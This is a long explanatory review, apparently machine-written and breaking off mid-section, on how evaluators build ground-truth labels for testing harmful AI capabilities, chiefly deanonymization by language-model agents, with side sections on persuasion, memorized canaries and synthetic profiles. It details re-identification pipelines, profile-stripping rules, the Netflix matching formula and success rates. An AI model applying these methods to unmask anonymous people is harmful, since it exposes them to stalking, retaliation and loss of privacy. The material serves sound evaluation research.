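# Building ground truth for evaluations of harmful AI capabilities that have no natural labels

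## Why some harmful capabilities have no known answers to test against

A harmful capability evaluation tests whether an AI system has especially dangerous knowledge or skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of research on general-purpose AI and its risks, gives the ability to aid in cyberattacks as an example. Other evaluations test what a system could do to particular people, such as unmask an anonymous writer, talk someone out of an opinion, or find someone who is easy to exploit and take advantage of them. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act already refers to benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

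To score a test, an evaluator needs the right answers. In mathematics, these are easy to get. GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems, has an answer for every problem, and a scoring program checks whether the model's answer matches it exactly. But if a system reads the posts of a forum account and names its owner, who has never told anyone that the account is theirs, the evaluator has no answer to compare the name with. The name may well be right, but only the owner could confirm it, and they have good reason to stay anonymous.

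The answers against which an evaluator scores a system's output are called the ground truth. The evaluator treats them as correct for the purpose of the test, though they may be wrong. Each answer is a label. A natural label is already on record without any work by the evaluator, such as the winner of an election. A constructed label exists because the evaluator produced it or had it produced. Maths problems fall somewhere between the two, since somebody has to write the answers down but anyone can check them afterwards. Natural labels are mostly missing for the harmful capabilities discussed here.

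### Scoring a system that may decline to answer

A system that tries to identify people can get a case right, get it wrong, or abstain by giving no name. One percentage cannot describe all three outcomes, so evaluators report two. Recall is the share of matchable queries (those with a true match to find) that the system answers correctly. Precision is the share of its answers, excluding abstentions, that are correct.

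Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, supply a convenient example. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked to their own LinkedIn pages, stripped the identifying details from a summary of each user's posts, and had an AI agent with web search look for the person. The agent named the right person 226 times and a wrong one 25 times, and it abstained 86 times. (The counts add up to 337, one short of the total.)

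- Recall: 226 / 338 ≈ 67%
- Precision: 226 / (226 + 25) = 226 / 251 ≈ 90%

If the same agent had guessed in all 86 cases where it declined to answer, and ten of those guesses had been correct by chance, recall would have risen slightly to about 70% and precision would have fallen from 90% to about 70%. Precision is the measure that matters to someone the system wrongly names as the author of a post.

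To measure precision, the evaluator must be able to check each name the system returns. Measuring recall also requires knowing how many of the queries had a findable answer, including those the system did not answer.

### When the answer exists but finding it would do the harm

Deanonymization, the linking of an anonymous account or record to a real person, always has a definite answer because somebody wrote the posts. But the writer has hidden their identity, and an evaluator who uncovered it to check the system would unmask them. For this reason, Lermen and colleagues declined to run their agent on any truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit account. The accounts that are easy to verify belong to people who were not hiding their identity.

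*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that differ in this respect. One used the Netflix Prize dataset, a collection of film ratings without names. The researchers drew pools of 1,000 users, copied a fragment of two to eight ratings from a user's record, blurred the scores and dates, and had an agent find the original record. Because the researchers had made each fragment from a known record, it had exactly one correct match, and they could report a success rate. With only two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, against 56.0% to 60.2% for an older hand-built matching method.

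The other experiment used search histories that AOL released in 2006. Ko and colleagues picked 40 histories with repeated searches related to the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests, and gave them to an agent with access to the web. They counted ten successes, meaning cases where the agent named a specific person and they could corroborate the name by hand from public evidence.

The ten out of forty is a count of persuasive cases, and Ko and colleagues rightly do not treat it as a recall of 25%. Nobody knows how many of the forty people left enough of a public trace to be found. If only twelve did, the agent did extremely well. The agent may also have named the right person for some of the other thirty histories without the researchers being able to confirm it. Conversely, some of the ten could be wrong, because the corroboration consisted of public evidence consistent with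 the search history, and a wrong person who happened to fit the clues could pass that check. Calculating a rate would require information that AOL's users never supplied.

Ko and colleagues add that realistic anonymized material with known identities is scarce and inherently risky to release. Even an evaluator who has the answers may be unable to share them, which makes the test hard for others to repeat.

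### When the answer is a comparison with something that never happened

Persuasion lacks labels because no one can observe what a person would have thought without the persuasive message, not because the answers are secret. Suppose a woman reads a chatbot's case for a carbon tax and supports the tax afterwards. Whether the chatbot changed her mind depends on what she would have thought at that same time had she not read it. She might have come to support the tax anyway after a conversation at work. Asking her does not settle the matter, because she never observed the alternative either.

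The missing quantity in persuasion is a treatment effect, the difference between what happens with an intervention and what would have happened without it. Only one of these outcomes can be observed for any one person, even with perfect records and the subject's full cooperation. This makes the gap deeper than the one in deanonymization, where at least one person could supply the missing answer. Researchers get around it by randomly assigning people to see the message or not and comparing the groups. This gives an average effect but doesn't identify the people whose minds the chatbot changed, so precision and recall can't be calculated.

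Measuring targeting, where a system chooses a victim or tailors its approach to one, requires another comparison. If a tailored message works on someone, the tailoring may not have mattered, because a generic message might have worked on the same person. The harm from choosing a victim well is only the harm beyond what a poorly chosen victim would have suffered.

### When nobody may carry out the act

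Some harms would be easy to score if evaluators could let them happen. If an AI system tried to empty a pensioner's bank account, the bank's records would show whether it succeeded. Evaluators cannot allow that attempt, so they must use a proxy task, which stands in for the harmful act and has a checkable answer.

Substitute tests measure a harmful capability only indirectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that test conditions differ from real-world use to varying degrees, so benchmarks miss risks in new domains and tasks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy", in which researchers turn an abstract idea of safety into scenarios or prompts, then reduce those to model outputs and a number. In that survey, 68% of the benchmarks rely on isolated single-turn exchanges, which cannot reproduce a scam that depends on three weeks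 of friendly messages.

Often the proxy has no exact answer either, so the evaluator has another model grade the output and uses its verdict as the label. These labels can be badly wrong. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which automated judges overestimated the success rate of attacks on models by a factor of three to four, depending on the model attacked.

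A single harm can present all of these obstacles. In a romance scam, the victim's vulnerability is private, the loss has to be compared with what would have happened otherwise, and researchers may not carry out the fraud to measure its effect. A remedy for one obstacle does not remove the others. With consent, researchers can learn a person's hidden identity, but not what that person would have believed without a message. Random assignment addresses that comparison, but defrauding the treatment group would still be impermissible.

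### What a score is evidence of

After making labels and scoring a system, an evaluator still has to work out what the score is evidence of. Psychologists have worked on this problem since at least the 1950s, because they have no known true values of intelligence or personality to check their tests against either. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought psychologists' methods to computer science. In this field, a construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Researchers must infer it from things they can observe, such as income, and every such inference rests on assumptions.

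Their example from American healthcare shows why it can be wrong to assume that costs reflect medical need. Hospitals use predictive models to choose which patients with complex conditions get extra care. The programmes are meant for the patients with the greatest needs, but many of the models predict costs instead, because past costs are on record. A patient with poor access to care runs up lower bills than an equally sick patient with good access. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not in similar health. Even perfectly accurate cost records would not have helped, because they measure spending rather than need.

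Construct validity is how far a test measures the ability its makers say it does. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is always a matter of degree, which an evaluator has to support by argument. External validity is how far a result holds for people, places and times outside the test. Salaudeen and colleagues list unrepresentative samples, unrealistic test conditions, and performance that shifts over time as threats to it.

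Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat relevance to real-world settings as one aspect of construct validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues keep external validity separate. The separation is useful for harmful capabilities. The Hacker News test by Lermen and colleagues comes close to measuring re-identification itself, since the agent had to find real people on the web. Its weakness is external validity, because everyone in the sample had published their identity, and the researchers expect such people to be easier to find than most. A multiple-choice quiz on manipulation tactics would have the opposite problem, since a model might score the same on it in any setting, but the score might reflect little besides vocabulary.

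Salaudeen and colleagues also argue that a test's validity depends on the claim drawn from it. For example, solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is fair evidence that a system can do textbook linear algebra exercises, which is a criterion, something an evaluator can measure directly. It is much weaker evidence of human-level mathematical reasoning, which is a construct. They quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." By that standard, the 67% recall on Hacker News is good support for a claim about people who had linked their accounts before someone removed the links from their profiles. The claim that AI agents can unmask anonymous writers needs further argument.

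### How well existing benchmarks do

Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark makers supply such arguments. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Keyword search, an automated screen and manual selection narrowed these to 445 articles that introduced a benchmark for language models, which 29 experts then coded. Most of the articles, 78.2%, defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. Some evidence for construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the articles, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

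Exact matching was by far the most common scoring method, used at least partly in 81.3% of the benchmarks, and it requires a known right answer. The field's habits come largely from problems that have one. An evaluator who invents a case in order to know its answer is still following common practice, since 40.7% of the benchmarks used constructed tasks, 28.5% used nothing else, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

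The percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the articles, average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that industry laboratories release without peer review, and its coverage ends before the agent evaluations of the past two years.

Even when a benchmark has labels, a rule with no ability to tell safe cases from unsafe ones can score well. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited four benchmarks of agent safety, including R-Judge, in which a model reads a record of an agent's actions and judges whether they were safe. A rule that always answers "unsafe" beat five of the model endpoints in the comparison. Such a rule has perfect recall for unsafe cases, and its precision also looks respectable if unsafe cases are common. The audit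 advises against relying on the F1 score alone, which combines precision and recall and gives no credit for recognising a safe case as safe.

### Ways to make the missing labels

Evaluators can create a known answer when none exists, but each method makes some part of the situation artificial. Some evaluators rearrange real records, as Lermen and colleagues did by removing links. Others write the evidence themselves, as Ko and colleagues did for InferLink, a benchmark built from paired sources that contain exactly one true link. Evaluators can also ask the people who know the answer. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had agents answer intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, and asked volunteers to rate the accuracy of an AI-written dossier on themselves.

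| Method | Known fact | Who knows it | Artificial part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld link: the evaluator removes a connection that its owner made public | Which two accounts belong to one person | The owner, the evaluator and anyone who saw the link | The anonymity |
| Split profile: the evaluator divides one person's record in two | That both parts come from the same person | The evaluator | The division into two accounts |
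| Planted identity: the evaluator writes or places a person's traces | Whom the traces describe | The evaluator | The traces, and often the person |
| Consenting subjects | Facts about the subjects' own lives | The subjects | A target who has agreed to the search |
| Randomised trial | The average difference between groups | The evaluator, after the trial, and for no single person | Who gets the message, and usually the setting |
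| Proxy task | The answer to the substitute task | The evaluator | The task itself |

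## Hiding links that are already known

For a withheld-link test, the evaluator looks for people who have publicly linked two of their accounts, for example by putting a LinkedIn address in a forum profile. The evaluator copies the forum account, deletes the address and anything else that directly identifies the owner, then asks the system whose account it is and checks its answer against the deleted link.

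A split profile needs only one account per person. The evaluator divides the account's posts into two piles, by date, by forum or at random, and treats each pile as a separate account. The evaluator then mixes in piles from many other people and asks the system to match the ones that came from the same person. Nobody needs to have linked two accounts beforehand, so almost any active user will do, and an evaluator can make thousands of labels this way.

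### The Netflix Prize attack

The best-known early test of this kind used film ratings. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. The company told the public that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find their own records in the data.

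Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that a stranger could identify a subscriber's record from a handful of film ratings and dates. They picked a record at random, copied a few of its ratings and dates, added some errors, and gave the result to a matching algorithm. The copied data represented what an office colleague might learn about someone's taste in films. This is the simplest form of a split profile, except that the copied data also stays in the original record, so there is always a match to find.

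The algorithm gives every record in the dataset a score. For each film in the clues, it adds points according to how closely the record's rating and date agree, and multiplies them by a weight of 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated that film. A film with 100 ratings therefore counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The algorithm then checks how far the best record stands out from the rest:

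eccentricity = (best score − second-best score) / standard deviation of all scores

If this comes to 1.5 or less, it names nobody.

The algorithm could identify 99% of records from eight ratings, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were up to 14 days off. With two ratings and dates up to three days off, it could identify 68%. For the other 32%, it still narrowed the 480,189 records to the equivalent of about eight equally likely ones. The researchers also deleted the right record and ran the search again to test for false matches, and the algorithm usually returned no match.

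Ratings are this revealing because hardly any two people have seen the same films, and most subscribers had no one else in the dataset with similar ratings. Several facts that identify nobody on their own can identify a person when combined. Looking back a decade later in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) traced this idea back at least 60 years.

When the clues come from outside the dataset, the correct match is no longer known. Narayanan and Shmatikov took a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films in public, and looked for their Netflix records. Two of them matched, with eccentricities of about 28 and 15, while nearly all the others scored 2 or less. Those two matches are very strong and probably right, but nobody confirmed them, and the paper gives no success rate. Netflix had released only about an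 eighth of its subscribers' records, so even if all the IMDb users had been customers, most would have had no record to find. The clues were also messier than the simulated ones. Some films appeared on only one of the sites, some users had left a comment without a score, and people may rate the same film on the two sites at unrelated times.

### The same test with AI agents

Ko and colleagues reran the Netflix test in 2026 with the pools of 1,000 subscribers described earlier. They changed each copied rating by one star half the time and shifted each date by up to 21 days in either direction. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 could write and run code but had no web access, and they received only general instructions to compare films, ratings and dates. The researchers ran the old algorithm on the same data with two settings, which tolerated date differences of up to 14 and 21 days.

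| Ratings known | Old method, 14 days | Old method, 21 days | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

In their summary, Ko and colleagues compare GPT-5's result for two ratings only with the 14-day setting, which slightly overstates the agent's advantage. If dates move by up to 21 days, a method that allows a difference of only 14 days rejects about a third of the true dates. GPT-5's lead over the better setting is 19 points, which is still large. Claude 4.5 did worse than the old method with two ratings, and its result varied by 19 points either way over three draws of the pool. Judging by its failed runs, it often didn't choose between several remaining candidates, whereas GPT-5 broke the tie with weak evidence such as how close the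 dates were. With six or eight ratings, the test hardly distinguishes the methods.

In 2008, the old method identified 68% of subscribers from two ratings, among 480,189 records. Here it identified 60% at best, among 1,000. A pool almost 500 times smaller should have made the task much easier, so the difference is probably due to the clues. The 2008 figure is based on exact ratings and on dates off by at most three days. An evaluator who adds noise to the clues is guessing what a real attacker would know, and here that guess seems to have affected the result more than the size of the pool did.

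### Bloggers with two blogs

Most people leave text behind rather than tables of ratings. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tried to match anonymous writing to its author by style, with as many as 100,000 candidates. Narayanan's blog post about the work, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), describes two tests that allow a nearly direct comparison between splitting a profile and withholding a link.

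In the first test, the researchers split three random posts from a blog and had the system identify which of 100,000 blogs they came from. The system's first choice was right 20% of the time, and the right blog was among its first 20 choices 35% of the time. For the second test, the researchers searched 3.5 million Google profiles for users who had listed more than one blog and collected about 2,000 pairs. They removed one blog from each pair and had the system look for its partner among the other 99,999. Accuracy fell to about 12%.

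The drop is probably worse than it looks, because in the second test the system had a whole blog to work from instead of three posts, and more text generally made authors easier to identify. But someone who writes about politics on one blog and cooking on another may change their tone along with the subject.

Letting the system abstain widens the gap between the two tests. In the split test, precision rose from 20% to over 80% while recall halved to 10%. With paired blogs, precision reached only a little over 50% when recall was halved.

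Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016), in *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, found a steeper drop with people who had publicly linked a Twitter account to a WordPress blog. After the researchers removed hashtags, tags and links, standard methods picked the right author 83.5% of the time when the known and unknown texts came from the same kind of site, but 34.3% of the time when they came from different kinds. Methods designed for the change of site raised the cross-site figure to as much as 70%, so part of the drop came from the standard methods rather than a lack of evidence in the text.

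Few people link their accounts, and even fewer of them write enough to be useful. Google profiles yielded fewer than one usable pair per thousand. Overdorf and Greenstadt collected thousands of users, but only about 200 had written the 10,000 words on each site that the experiments required. The people who remain in such a sample are unusually open and talkative.

### Hacker News accounts without their links

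Lermen and colleagues built two tests from withheld links. One is the web search for 338 Hacker News users, where recall was 67%. A language model removed from the profiles anything that leads straight to the owner when searched, such as a personal web address, a social media handle or the name of a code repository. If the user had founded a named project, the model replaced the name with a general description. It kept institutions, locations, hobbies, colleagues' names and even local cafés, on the grounds that searching for a café doesn't lead straight to its customers.

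This rule is sensible, but it leaves many identifying details in place. Someone who wants to stay anonymous may avoid naming their university or colleagues, but the people in this sample had no reason to leave these out.

Two smaller tests on Reddit forums show that the agent's success depends heavily on what is left after stripping. The first used 25 people on academic forums whose usernames were their real names. The agent correctly identified 13 and misidentified five (52% recall, 72% precision). The second used 36 people on a careers forum who had posted their own LinkedIn address to get advice on a résumé. The agent correctly identified only nine and misidentified one (25% recall, 90% precision). Many of these users had written about little except generic software engineering, so their stripped profiles contained few details to search for. The samples are small and the percentages rough,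 but the gap between 25% and 67% is too wide to be explained by chance.

Answer leaks are hard to prevent in tests on the open web. Deleting a link from a copy of a profile leaves the original online, so an agent that finds the user's real Hacker News page could read the answer there.

In their other test with Hacker News accounts, Lermen and colleagues had the system search a fixed list of candidates instead of the web, and they reversed the direction of the search. The system received a LinkedIn profile and had to find the same person's stripped account among about 89,000 active Hacker News users. The test used 987 LinkedIn profiles whose matching accounts were known. The other accounts in the pool served as distractors.

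The system used a language model to summarise each account, then searched for similar summaries to narrow the pool to the 100 nearest. A second model picked one of these or abstained, and a third checked the pick and gave it a confidence score. The researchers could trade recall for precision by changing the minimum score they accepted, which let them report recall at a fixed precision.

At 90% precision, recall was about 55%. The similarity search alone reached 26.3%, and a version of the Netflix algorithm adapted to 332 professional attributes, such as programming languages and employers, reached 0.1%. Having the checking model reason at length instead of briefly made no difference at 90% precision, but it raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision.

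Recall at 99% precision depends on very few cases. If the system found 45.1% of 987 people, it named about 445 correctly and can have made only four or five mistakes, so even a few labeling errors matter. Eight people in the sample had linked several Hacker News accounts to one LinkedIn page, and the researchers spotted four more second accounts from evidence such as matching names and companies. They accepted any of a person's accounts as a correct answer. If they had overlooked those four accounts and the system had confidently returned them, four correct answers would have been counted as mistakes, nearly as many as 99% precision allows. Recall at this precision also varies between analyses. When Lermen and colleagues studied the effect of pool size, it was 33.0% with all 89,000 candidates.

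### Splitting Reddit by forum and by year

Linked accounts were too rare to build a much larger dataset, so Lermen and colleagues split individual users' posts in two. For one dataset, they collected everyone who had written in 2024 both in Reddit's largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, such as the forum for horror films. They used each person's posts in the large forum as the query and their posts in the smaller ones as the candidate. A language model converted each side into a list of films with ratings and dates, usually estimating the rating from the tone of the comment. The researchers kept only the 9,781 users with at least one film on both lists, and every query had its match in the pool.

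Recall was 8.5% at 90% precision. It varied enormously with the number of films that a user had mentioned on both sides:

| Films on both lists | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| All | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Almost half of the users had only one shared film, so the overall recall largely reflects people who gave the system very little evidence. The same system would have scored several times higher on a sample of devoted film fans. But requiring at least one shared film raises recall, because it excludes people who never mention the same film twice, and a system that sees only film opinions could not be expected to match them. If the sample had included as many of these people as of the users who were kept, and the system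 had matched none of them, recall would have been about 4% instead of 8.5%.

The researchers also tried an adapted version of the Netflix algorithm on the same films, ratings and dates, and it had zero recall at 99% precision. An algorithm of the same family had earlier identified 68% of Netflix subscribers from two ratings. The change in the clues explains much of the drop. In the Netflix tests, the evaluator copied the clues from the subscriber's record and made them less precise, whereas each Reddit user wrote both sides separately. Most of the films a user mentions in one place may be missing from the other, and the model has to estimate star ratings from written comments. The Netflix tests measure how well an attacker can identify people using facts that are in the record, but someone still has to obtain those facts.

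For the other dataset, Lermen and colleagues split people's comments by time. They started from public archives and kept users who met these conditions:

- at least three years between their first and last comments
- at least 200 comments in total
- no more than 24 comments a day on average, to exclude automated accounts
- no username ending in "bot", "gpt" or "mods", and no place on a hand-made list of bots

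For each user, the researchers chose the dividing date that left the most comments in the smaller half. They then discarded comments from the six months on each side of that date and dropped anyone with fewer than 100 comments left in either half. The earlier half was the query and the later half was the candidate. The main test had 5,000 queries and 10,000 candidates. Half of the candidates were distractors, which came from users who were not among the queries. Another 5,000 queries had no matching candidate, so the researchers could measure how often the system correctly abstained.

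Recall reached 67.3% at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99%. A Netflix-style comparison of the forums people had posted in reached only 0.4% and 0.2%.

Much of the system's success came from its last step, in which a model compared proposed matches two at a time and ranked them all by plausibility. Without this step, recall was 47.8% at 90% precision and 20.3% at 99%. The ranking only works with a large batch of queries, so these lower figures better indicate what someone looking for one particular person could do. The higher figures, which include the ranking, apply to linking accounts in bulk.

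Here are the four main tests together, with the strongest version of the system in each:

| Test by Lermen and colleagues | Construction | Queries | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News to real name | Withheld link | 338 | The open web | 67% | – |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | Withheld link | 987 | About 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Film forums | Split by community | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |
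| Reddit histories | Split by time | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The highest and lowest results at 90% precision both come from splitting Reddit accounts, so readers can judge very little about a test's difficulty from the fact that it used split profiles. In the film test, the system saw opinions about films, while in the time test it could use anything people had revealed in hundreds of comments, such as where they live, what work they do and what pets they have. The researchers also used different models and ranking methods in the two tests, so the difference in data may not explain the whole gap.

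### What makes a test easier or harder

The crudest way to split an account is at random. In *Anti-Aliasing on the Web*, Novak, Raghavan and Tomkins (2004) took 100 posts from each of 100 users of a message board about American court cases and randomly split each user's posts into two sets of 50. They then used an algorithm to find each set's partner among the other 199 sets, and it ranked the correct one first 87% of the time. A random split can put posts from the same argument in both sets, which an algorithm can then match by the content of that argument.

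A time gap removes this kind of help. Two halves with a year between them can't share last week's news or a running complaint about a landlord, so the system has to rely on things that last. That makes the task harder, and closer to linking an abandoned account with its successor. However, the researchers partly prepared the system in the Reddit test for the gap by instructing the summarising model to look for traits that would still hold in a different year and skip temporary ones, such as looking for a job. This is a fair way to build the best possible system for the test, and they tuned it on a separate set of users. But an attacker with two accounts of unknown age wouldn't know in advance which details to ignore.

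Activity filters make the task easier. Everyone in the time test had at least 100 comments on each side of the dividing date, and the choice of date evened out the two halves. Many real second accounts have far less text, because people open them to ask one embarrassing question. In the blog experiments, accuracy rose from 20% to between 30% and 35% when an author had 40 to 50 known posts instead of the average 20.

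Some exclusions happen by accident. In the time test, the summarising model refused to process 83 users because of inappropriate content, and the researchers dropped them. They were well under 1% of the 15,000 people involved, so dropping them can't have changed the result much. But people who post such content probably have more reason than most to keep their accounts separate, and a stricter model would have excluded more of them.

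An evaluator can strip too little from the posts or too much. If a signature is left in, the test measures whether the system can read a signature. Novak and colleagues deleted signatures, titles and quoted text for this reason, then read many posts by hand to look for other giveaways. If every distinctive detail is gone, as was nearly the case on the careers forum without any editing, even an excellent system will fail, and the low score will reflect the editing. Ideally, the stripped posts would keep the same details that a person who wanted to hide would have left in. Nobody has measured what those are, for the same reason that the labels are missing.

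Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that testing on split profiles, like testing on withheld links, may overstate recall, because two halves of one account are bound to be alike. They put more weight on how rarely the system names the wrong person.

### Topic and writing style

When a system matches two halves of a split account, it may have relied on the person's writing style or topics. Both are usually the same in each half, so a high score doesn't show which one the system used.

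The court-case message board shows how strongly topic can dominate the matching. When Novak and colleagues matched the 200 half-accounts by the words they contained, they recovered 91 of the 100 pairs. They recovered 66 from misspellings alone and 12 from punctuation alone. Word choice includes style, but also the names of suspects and towns. When they mixed posts from a board about a murder case with posts from one about the Iraq war, the algorithm tended to separate the same person's posts on different subjects until they reduced the weight of words peculiar to one board.

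They also ran the algorithm on 400 real accounts with no artificial splits, and checked 12 of the less obvious matches by reading the posts. They judged nine to be right and two wrong, and could not decide about the last. One of the wrong matches linked a moderator and another user who had nothing in common except that both answered technical questions about the board's software.

Researchers who want to measure style have to remove the influence of topic deliberately. The 2012 blog study counted only function words such as "since" and "because", which people use in different proportions whatever they are writing about. It combined these counts with other features of grammar and form, for about 1,200 features in all. But accuracy fell from 20% to 12% when the text came from an author's other blog, so either style changes with the setting or the features still reflected topic to some extent.

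Lermen and colleagues did not try to separate style from content, and used content as their main signal. This is legitimate for testing whether a system can link accounts, because an attacker doesn't care which clue works. But the distinction matters to someone who wants to know how to stay hidden. According to *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?*, changing one's style by hand seemed to be enough to defeat the 2012 system. It would do little against a system that uses details such as a hometown, a profession and a rare pet.

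It also affects which real cases a split profile resembles. Novak and colleagues list reasons for having several accounts on a message board. A person banned by a moderator may return under a new name and keep writing about the same topics, and a split profile imitates that fairly well. Someone who opens a second account to talk about an illness or an employer will try not to mention that subject on the first. None of the Reddit splits reproduces this, since even in the film test people discussed films on both sides of the split. The paired blogs come closer, but the bloggers had listed both blogs on a public profile.

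## Invented people and planted identities

Withheld links and split profiles both depend on what real people happened to write. An evaluator who writes the evidence can decide who the right answer is, how many clues point to that person and who else might be mistaken for them. But the test then depends on the evaluator's idea of how people reveal their identities.

### Planting a secret and looking for it

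The idea is older than AI agents and comes from research on memorization, the tendency of a language model to repeat pieces of its training text. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number.

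They knew what to look for because they had planted it. But a model may also find a string likely without having memorized it, so Carlini and colleagues compared each planted secret, which they called a canary, with all the secrets they could have planted and didn't. They drew the canary at random from a set R of possible strings, trained the model, and ranked every string in R by how probable the model found it:

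exposure = log₂(size of R) − log₂(rank of the canary)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so a canary that ranks first has an exposure of about 30, and one that ranks thousandth has an exposure of about 20. A canary halfway down the list, where an unplanted number would rank on average, has an exposure of 1.

They also varied the number of copies. In Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, canaries that appeared once in about a billion sequences were not measurably memorized. With 10,000 copies, exposure reached 10, which puts the canary in the top thousandth of the alternatives but is far too low for anyone to extract it. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs memorized a canary completely after four copies.

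For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) generated biographies of invented people, each with nine attributes such as name, nationality and birthday. They randomly assigned each biography to appear between 0 and 256 times in a language model's training text, and trained matching models on the same text without the biographies. The random assignment let them separate the effect of repetition from differences in how easy the biographies were to learn. The same number of copies had a weaker effect on the model when the training text was larger.

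Unlike random digits, facts about realistic invented people partly predict one another. Wei and colleagues chose names to suit the nationalities, so a model might guess a nationality from a name without remembering the biography. Accuracy on the biographies that appeared zero times shows how much a model can get right by guessing. Any test with realistic people needs a control like this.

Evaluators can plant details in finished products too. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) describes an audit that gave invented personal details, including health information and card numbers, to accounts on commercial AI agents and then queried the agents' memory.

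### Wholly fictional people

A planted secret tests whether a system reveals information it was given, while unmasking a writer requires inferring something the text never states. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthPAI, an early public test of this kind of inference. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles, each with an age, sex, income, location, birthplace, education, occupation, relationship status and writing style. Each profile then guided an AI agent in a simulated version of Reddit. The agents were told to let their background show without stating it, and they wrote 7,823 comments in 103 threads.

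A profile specifies the author's attributes, but the comments may not reveal them. A nurse who writes only about sourdough, for example, gives no clue to her occupation. GPT-4 therefore tagged the attributes that a reader could infer from each comment, and a person checked and corrected the tags. Yukhymenko and colleagues kept an attribute as a label only if the verified tag agreed with the profile, which left 1,110 of the 2,400 attributes in the 300 profiles. SynthPAI therefore tests only attributes that a reader had already inferred. It can't show how often people reveal their attributes, because the filter removed the cases where they didn't.

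GPT-4 did best of the 18 models, getting 76% of the labels right. The models ranked in the same order as on real Reddit comments, but accuracy was about 10% lower on average. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy mainly to the instruction not to state facts openly, since real people sometimes give their age, town and income in a single post. According to *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), the invented users also have fewer and much shorter posts than real Reddit users. SynthPAI is good evidence of how models rank at this task, but weaker evidence of how accurate they would be on real people.

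Guessing someone's attributes is also only part of identifying them. Whether a few facts single a person out depends on how many others share them, and an evaluator who invents a population determines that number, often without meaning to. Two SynthPAI profiles usually share at most one attribute, so two or three correct guesses would nearly always single out one of the 300 profiles, while the same guesses might fit 50,000 people in a real country.

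Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, object to wholly synthetic people because some people are easier to single out than others, and a test can only reflect this if its population has the right number of each kind. For example, a 30-year-old female chief executive is easier to single out than a 50-year-old male one. They take real combinations of facts, such as birth date and race, from a sample of US census records, add an invented name and address, and have a language model write a text that mentions some of these details. An anonymization tool cleans the text, and an attacking model infers what it can from what remains. If the attacker recovers a direct identifier such as the address, the person counts as re-identified. Otherwise, they estimate how many Americans share the inferred facts, and count the person as re-identified if the estimate is below five. This way, nobody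 has to search for the real person behind the census record. The re-identification risk that remained after cleaning was 44% when the text gave identifiers in their standard form and 69% when it gave them in unusual forms.

Invented people also need to be consistent with each other. *ProfileFoundry* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) released profiles of 100,000 fictional adults from eight countries. Its generator first selects a type of household, then fills it with people whose ages, surnames, addresses and family ties fit together, and finally works backwards to give each person a history of moves, jobs and marriages. All 90,000 profiles from the five countries with full checks passed every consistency rule, though Selvam and Ghosh state that this doesn't make the rules realistic. The generator missed its own target for matching the distribution of age, education and marital status in real populations,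 with average gaps of 7.4 to 8.9 percentage points against a limit of 7.

### Records with one built-in match

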